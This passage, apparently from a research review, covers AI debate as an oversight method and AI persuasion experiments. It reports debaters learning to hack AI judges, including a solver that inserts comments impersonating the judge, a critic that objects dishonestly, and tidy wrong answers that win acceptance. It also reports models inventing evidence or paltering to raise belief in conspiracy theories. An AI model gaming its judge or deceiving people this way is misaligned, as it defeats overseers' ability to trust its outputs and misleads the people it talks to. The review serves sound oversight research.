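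Only about 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used one of the techniques, and they agreed with that side less often than other participants did (48% versus 63%). Spotting a technique may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about this after the verdict, and people may be more inclined to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Participants who correctly identified that side were no more accurate about the culprit than the others. Familiarity with the technique didn't protect people either.

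Participants who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of the difference came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which a guest's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. People who relied on the marks usually identified the thief, while many others suspected a colonel whose suit pockets could hold a necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, those who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. These results don't show whether asking judges to concentrate on physical evidence would help.

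### How debate can help and still be exploitable

The two 2026 studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Carro and colleagues measured whether people got closer to the truth when the debaters were evenly matched, while Liu and colleagues measured whether verdicts moved when only one debater used a trick. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged without a debate, so their study can't show whether debate helped. Debate could bring people closer to the truth when the debaters are evenly matched and still mislead them when only one uses a trick.

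In the combined sample from the study of scientific topics, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. If only the debaters defending false statements had used tricks, and the tricks had shifted verdicts by the 8.6 points found in the other study, final accuracy would have been about 50%, and nearly all the gain would have disappeared. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the two studies used different questions and participants, but it shows that the effect of the tricks is similar in size to the gain in accuracy.

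The effects might cancel out if honest debaters used the same tricks, but this isn't known because Liu and colleagues never had both sides use a technique in the same debate. The results of Khan and colleagues are more encouraging because greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more. But their debaters could quote a text that the honest side knew would support its position. Persuasive skill probably favors truth when debaters use it to find decisive evidence, but favors neither side when they use it to make weak evidence sound strong. Only training experiments can show whether debaters learn to exploit judges as training continues.

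Combining several judges' verdicts would not necessarily solve the problem, because a trick that sways most people in the same direction would also sway the combined verdict. Giving more weight to confident judges could make the results worse. More confident people were more often right on the scientific topics, but fewer than half of the detective-story participants who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right.

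### What one-off judgments can't show

Most participants in the 2026 studies judged a single debate. A professional supervisor would judge hundreds and might learn to recognize empty jargon. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* took part repeatedly and learned the right answer after every session. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the 21 best of 30. Both groups were much more accurate than the online participants. Their practice may have helped, and so may the quotations, but none of these experiments tests the two separately.

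Paid participants also have little at stake. Liu and colleagues paid a bonus of 50 cents for naming the right culprit. Carro and colleagues told people not to look anything up, as the experiment required, but a supervisor who doubted a claim about supersonic flight would search for it. These studies may therefore underestimate what people could do with debate as one tool among several. But they may also overestimate it, because the questions were short and factual. Supervisors of advanced AI will have to judge long chains of technical reasoning, and may find a sound argument as hard to follow as a flawed one.

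The experiments measured beliefs within minutes of the debate, so they can't show whether corrections last. People who change their minds about an unfamiliar technology may return to their old view once they forget the arguments.

A few hundred verdicts are enough to estimate how judges do on average, but they can easily miss rare failures. Suppose that on one question in 500 there is a false argument that fools almost everyone. An experiment with 100 questions, the number Carro and colleagues wrote, would have about an 18% chance of including at least one such question. A debater that had learned where judges go wrong might find these questions far more often than it would by chance.

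## Experiments that use debate to train AI systems

A debater trained on judges' verdicts can learn where judges go wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score (the reward) for each attempt at a task and gradually produces more of whatever scored well. Suppose 1% of a model's answers initially include a false claim that an expert has checked them. A judge accepts 90% of those answers but only 60% of the others, whether or not the answers are correct. If each kind of answer becomes more common in proportion to its acceptance rate, the false claim will appear in more than half of all answers after 12 rounds of training and in 97% after 20.

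Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. When the reward comes from a judge's verdicts, researchers call it judge hacking. Training tests a judge on arguments that have already won many times, unlike a one-off experiment, which uses whatever arguments the debaters happen to make.

### Training with no opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on school mathematics problems. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then learned to prefer the kind it had accepted. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning so that it would make many mistakes, and separately checked its answers against the correct ones. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The accepted mistakes were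 short, tidy solutions with arithmetic errors, and the model had not learned to pad its answers or flatter the judge.

Adding judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had three models from different developers vote on the answers, and an answer counted as accepted only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterward, although two of the three models weren't used in the training.

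Changing the order of the judge's work helped much more. A judge told to solve the problem and compare its result with the proposed answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. But this judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself. The method helps much less when the judge can't solve the problem, which is the situation debate is meant for.

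Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against eight judges, in 12 pairings. In one pairing, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy. In one answer that a judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's acceptance, the larger model gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, and the smaller one showed no clear gain.

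Wang tested whether the pace of judge hacking depends on the judge's ability or on its lead over the model. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its model was hacked sooner, which suggests the lead matters less than the judge's ability. If so, a good judge might stay useful as the systems it supervises improve. But 12 judge-model pairings are too few to settle the question, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

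### Adding a critic

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an encouraging early result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. After they trained models to win debates about a long text, AI judges answered questions about the text more accurately. Training consultants to persuade a judge did not improve the judges' accuracy.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent judge hacking. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, chose competition mathematics because they could check the answers. Their training worked like this:

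1. A model playing Alice writes a solution to a problem.
2. The same model, now playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
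5. The training algorithm updates the model in both roles but never changes the judge.

The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

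Debate therefore added 2.1 points, about 45% of the 4.7 points that training on the true answers added. Its larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell when she trained without Bob, but with him her accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training then.

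The 2-point gain in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure also depends on a single run with the true answers. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

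### What Alice and Bob learned

When Alice had no opponent, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the debate, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts in her mathematics.

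Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded, because he received more reward when Alice lost. He pointed out steps she had skipped, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, for example. A version of Bob instructed to argue against Alice learned the same behavior.

In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They can tolerate his lies because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Experiments with human judges used a different standard of success, since they measured what the judge believed. A debate can mislead its judge and still be useful in training, as long as Alice learns to give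 right answers.

Bob's dishonesty becomes a problem when he wins regardless of what Alice writes. In early runs without word limits, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. If right and wrong solutions both lose, Alice has no reason to prefer the right ones. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Human judges may have the same weakness, since longer arguments also seemed to sway them in the detective-story experiment.

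The researchers fixed this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limits kept the judge reliable, but they also restrict honest criticism. If a mistake on the last line of a proof follows from a definition on the first, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain why. A limit short enough to prevent bluster could leave the judge unable to recognize a subtle error. The limits also rule out the long exchanges that, in theory, give debate most of its power.

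Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then hacked the judge sooner. Letting her answer Bob's critique made no difference with the normal judge, but it restored most of the accuracy lost with the weaker one. The arguments in the weaker judge's debates were poor, as Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and she replied in capital letters.

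In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting Alice or opposing her. He improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for classifying her solutions himself, he learned to do it well. Bob could therefore learn to classify the solutions more easily than he could learn to persuade this judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

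### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment that Wells and colleagues ran the same year. That experiment also paired a solver with a critic on mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first said that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

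The solver could improve under a bad judge because its training depended on differences in reward. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 4% of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but their average reward is still two and a half times that of wrong ones. Training fails when that difference disappears, as it probably did when Bob's critiques had no word limit.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy, because the model could already solve and judge most of them, which left little for debate to teach. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by restricting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model. The length of the critiques may matter as much, because Wells and colleagues allowed several hundred words per turn, and Bob also took over the debate when he could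 write at length. In both experiments, then, an unrestrained critic learned to hack the judge, but the results differed on whether the solver still improved when that happened.

### Whether the judge can use the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't train any models, but it helps explain when a critic makes the reward more accurate. In the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than after consultancy. Accepting a wrong answer is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for that answer. In one pairing where the critic didn't help, the judge checked the solution in at least 67% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in no more than 31% with a critic.

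Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* They report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. But for training, the more useful comparison is with a judge who reads the answer alone, as in the DeepMind experiment. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones (1 is perfect).

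| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
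| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

By this comparison, a critique clearly helped in four of the eight. In mathematics, debate did better than consultancy partly because a consultant's extra arguments made the judge perform worse.

The critics in this study could agree with the solution, and nothing rewarded them for objecting. Judges seem to have relied on the critics' honesty. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is due to harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's view without checking it. Such a judge would do badly in training, where a critic that is rewarded more for objecting learns to object to everything.

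It isn't clear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment used a substitute for training that takes less compute. A model wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers selected the ones that scored best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Both findings could be right, because picking the best of a few dozen solutions is a much weaker form of optimization than a long training run, which gives the model writing solutions time to learn how to beat a critic that never changes.

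### Taking persuasion out of the reward

A critic gains nothing from a false objection if its reward depends on an external check. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a short biography and a critic names one fact that is probably wrong. A separate program checks that fact against Wikipedia, and the critic earns a reward only if the fact is wrong. On a test of eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. Training that checked every fact reached 87% with nearly six times as many checks. The critic here decides what to check, which is useful when checks are reliable but take substantial resources.

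In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which one side estimates how likely each part of a claim is to be true. A stronger AI model decided the final questions. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can reach, but their model had only about a billion parameters and may have been too weak to play well. The result shows that a theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure good training, but it is weak evidence of how larger models would do.

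### From AI judges to people

These training experiments used AI judges and tasks with checkable answers, so any conclusion about human judges or open questions is an inference. Human judges might do better, since Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges. However, the debaters in that study had not been trained to exploit the people judging them.

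People would also struggle to judge enough debates. If a training run needed 100,000 verdicts and each took ten minutes, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to judge them all. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply the rewards, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. The people would then need to notice judge hacking from a small sample of debates.

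Open questions, such as which line of research to fund, may be harder still because the judge may have little to rely on except how convincing the arguments are. In mathematics, a judge can redo some of the work, and the one in the DeepMind experiment could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest measuring success on open questions with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. But in Zhou's experiment, a model more than three times the size of the original judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterward, so a stronger judge could mistake more persuasive errors for progress.

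## Experiments in which an AI argues with a person

In a judged debate, a person listens while two AI systems attack each other's arguments. When an AI system argues with a person directly, that person has to both rebut its arguments and judge them, and nobody else will catch the weak ones they miss. Researchers choose the AI's side, so they can have it defend both true and false claims and compare how much each changes people's minds.

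### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues made this comparison in their experiments on conspiracy theories. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. They rated how likely it was to be true, averaging 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. A language model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and participants rated it again. The researchers let the model invent evidence in all but one experiment. An automated fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false, so people whose belief in a theory increased were nearly always moving toward an error.

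| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
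| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it moved people about as far toward a theory as away from it. Among the newer models, Claude was somewhat more persuasive when arguing the false side and Gemini when arguing the true side, so the true side had no consistent advantage. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed.

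GPT-5.2 isn't in the table because it usually ignored the instruction to mislead people into believing the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked with it ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

Participants were a weak check on the other models. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's arguments as slightly stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5), and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. Across all four experiments, people who already trusted AI changed their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Such trust would raise both the correction rate and the corruption rate.

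### Where the true side did better

The true side produced more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, shifts of at least 40 points were more than twice as common after the case against a theory as after the case for it, and the newer models produced a similar pattern. Some of this gap may come from the rating scale, because the average participant started above the midpoint, and someone who starts at 62, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

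False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the AI had promoted a theory, participants read a notice that it might have lied. They then talked with another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

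Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, since it came within minutes and the system delivering it had an exact record of what each person had heard. Even so, it didn't fully undo the effect of the false case. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against a theory ended about 12 points below their starting belief, and those who heard the false case before the correction were still about 6 points more convinced than that group. In the second experiment the difference was about 10 points. Part of the difference may arise because the corrector's task was to rebut particular false claims instead of the whole theory.

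The clearest advantage for truth was in what people said they would post. In the experiment with the four newer models, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory, the share who would post in favor rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

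Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If real posts follow the same pattern, people will be more likely to pass on an AI's correction than an error it has convinced them of. Public debate could then favor truth even when private conversations don't. But the posts in the experiment had no readers, so participants couldn't gain followers by writing something sensational.

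### Misleading people with true facts

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these, it often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. In the other 85%, it promoted the theory with only 64% of its usual effect. By a rough calculation, a little over half of the total reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from the conversations in which the model didn't take its assigned side.

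This truth advantage came from the AI that supplied the arguments, not from the people who heard them. The advantage therefore depends on whether the AI can tell what is true and whether the person writing its instructions tells it to be truthful, which someone running a disinformation campaign would not do.

Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points under the instruction, because a model can mislead people without saying anything false. For example, someone who wants to convince you that a restaurant poisoned its customers could truthfully say that three diners fell ill in March, that the owner refused an interview, and that an inspector visited in April. They could leave out that the diners had caught flu from each other, that the owner never gives interviews, and that the inspector visits every April.

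Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. They separately analyzed the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores in each experiment. When GPT-4o promoted a theory in these conversations, belief in it still rose by about 11 points in both of the first two experiments and by 5 points under the accuracy instruction.

Paltering is hard to catch by checking facts one at a time, because every sentence about the restaurant would pass. The listener needs the facts the speaker left out. Debate should be well suited to exposing this kind of deception, because an opponent has a reason to look for the facts that a lone adviser has a reason to hide.

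### What changes people's minds

This line of research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20%. This was surprising because influential theories held that such beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence.

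Possible explanations included that people thought the AI was neutral, enjoyed a friendly conversation, or were worn down by long replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations on 2,193 believers by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants' belief averaged about 81 out of 100 at the start.

| What participants did | Average fall in belief |
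|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | |
| Had the original kind of conversation | 10.9 |
| Had a conversation that the researchers presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Had a conversation after a warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Talked with an AI that had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Talked with an AI that kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| Talked with an AI that avoided facts and reasoning | 3.8 |
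| **GPT-5.2** | |
| Had the original kind of conversation | 14.6 |
| Read a single message tailored to their reasons | 11.8 |
| Talked about something unrelated | 1.4 |

The effect clearly weakened only when the AI argued without facts and reasoning. In that case it still said the theory was false, but relied on stories and appeals to feeling.

The debate condition in *Just the Facts* bears on Mill's worry that partisans reject a truth because an opponent said it. Participants defending a strong belief against a declared opponent changed their minds as much as those who thought they were having an ordinary conversation. Students at debating competitions stayed biased toward their side after an hour of argument, but they wanted to win in front of adjudicators. In *Just the Facts*, only the description of the exchange changed, and participants had no audience and no prize to lose. The experiment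 was also too small to detect modest differences, and its results are consistent with a debate format that weakens the effect by as much as a third.

The AI converted fewer people than the average changes suggest. Of those who began by leaning toward their theory, 16.5% leaned against it after the original conversation with GPT-4, and 23% did after the one with GPT-5.2. If we treat the theories as false, these are correction rates of about 0.17 and 0.23. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot defending the right answer persuaded 76% of the people who had started with the wrong one. Those participants had little confidence in their answers, and an answer to a physics puzzle is rarely part of someone's worldview.

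*Just the Facts* also does not test whether the truth has an advantage, because the AI always argued for the side the evidence supported. Facts and reasoning persuaded people in that study, but invented facts also persuaded people in the experiments where models could lie. Listeners may respond to any claim that sounds like relevant evidence.

### Theories about events that have just happened

An approach that relies on facts might fail when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after two shootings in the United States, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all held a conspiratorial view of the event.

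Arguing with the AI lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting, compared with talking to it about something unrelated. These effects were roughly half the size of GPT-5.2's effect on established theories in *Just the Facts*, but 5.6 and 6.5 points larger than the effect of reading a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI used less factual argument than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what evidence would change their minds, and told them to rely on credible sources.

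These changes are harder to call corrections. A few days after the shooting, a well-calibrated person would have been unsure about the gunman's motives, and the same appeals to caution would have lowered belief in a real plot. The experiments can't show how often that would happen, because the AI never argued against a conspiracy that turned out to exist. In the Trump experiment, trust in the official explanation didn't measurably rise, so the AI seems to have made people less certain of their own story without giving them another. That trust rose by 5 points in the Kirk experiment, when investigators had released more information.

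The evidence that these effects carry over to later events is mixed. Two months after the first Trump shooting, police arrested a second gunman. People who had earlier argued with the AI had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about him. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan. But participants who had argued with the AI scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

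### More persuasive and less accurate

The experiments on conspiracy theories mostly used models as their developers had released them. Outside the laboratory, people who want to persuade others may look for the training and instructions that make a model most persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects accuracy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Most of these issues have no agreed right answer, so the researchers checked the 466,769 factual claims that the models made, using an automated checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

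Most of the claims (81%) were accurate. The most persuasive strategy was to have the model present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the models whose persuasiveness increased most with the factual strategy also became less accurate. With a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. With GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

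The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. In one method, they trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. In the other, they trained the AI to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The table shows the effect of both methods on Llama models, and the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

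| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The pattern resembles judge hacking, since selecting replies for persuasiveness made them less accurate even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. The loss of accuracy was small, but the method chose among only a dozen drafts. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. They therefore contained between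 six and seven false claims instead of about one, and roughly three times as many true ones.

The models seem to have made more false claims because they said more, and the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but not more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. Among the models that promoted conspiracy theories, Gemini and Grok made up far more than Claude but persuaded people no better.

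The choice of topic may explain why the accuracy instruction, by contrast, made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Someone arguing for or against a tax can give up false claims and still have plenty of true facts to use, while someone arguing that the moon landing was faked has very few. If so, requiring accuracy would favor truth most where the evidence strongly supports one side, and do little in an ordinary political argument.

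### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. In each conversation, either an AI or a human argued for a position, usually on British policy, and the listeners weren't told which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

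| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments outperformed the average AI result by more than chance would explain. Among listeners who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. In another experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised average donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity.

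For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their 1-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This suggests that the AI won by saying more rather than by choosing better words. But the researchers changed length and speed together,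 so the result can't show which mattered. The debaters also couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have held them back.

This explanation is compatible with the finding in *Just the Facts* that shorter replies with a third fewer claims worked just as well. If the number of claims matters as much as it seemed to in the contest with the debaters, the AI would have lost about 1.5 points by making a third fewer claims, which is too small a difference for that study to detect.

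Listeners didn't penalize falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found both kinds were about equally associated with persuasion. People in these conversations mostly didn't resist being swayed by sheer quantity, as Blasi had hoped audiences would.

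If skill matters this much more than truth, the better-equipped side will tend to win whether or not it is right. Suppose a champion debater argues for the truth and an AI for a falsehood, each in a separate conversation with the same person. If the effects in the table simply added up, that person would end up about 4 or 5 points closer to the falsehood. This is only an illustration, because nobody in these experiments heard both sides, and an opponent who could answer the AI might cancel all of its effect or even reverse it.

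Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2025 experiments had found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month. A single misleading conversation about politics may therefore do little lasting harm, but people can talk to a chatbot every day.

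### Whether people argue back

People usually resist persuasion by thinking of objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people did this less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

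Participants who believed they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however," gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy winning someone over but see no point in trying with an AI, because they think its position is fixed. Arguing back would have reminded them why they held their original view.

Further experiments fit this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI lost some of its advantage, when the researchers told them that the AI could change its mind or when they had the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage also shrank when participants read a one-way message, since they couldn't argue with either kind of partner.

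Other evidence is mixed on whether people find an argument more persuasive when they think it comes from an AI. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a study of short debates in which people who thought their opponent was an AI changed their opinions more. Participants had to guess what their opponent was, so those who guessed "AI" may have differed from the rest in other ways. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more receptive to opposing messages labeled as AI, because they thought an AI was better informed and less intent on persuading them. That effect appeared with written messages, where Tomaino found that the AI's advantage shrank. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that arguments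 against conspiracy theories worked whether people thought they came from a machine or a person.

The subject of the argument may explain part of the disagreement. Anyone can think of reasons to exercise in the evening, so a participant who doesn't bother to think of them gives up a real defense. Someone facing a dozen unfamiliar facts about a conspiracy theory may be unable to argue back, whether to a person or an AI. If so, believing they are talking to an AI should affect people most when they know enough to argue back.

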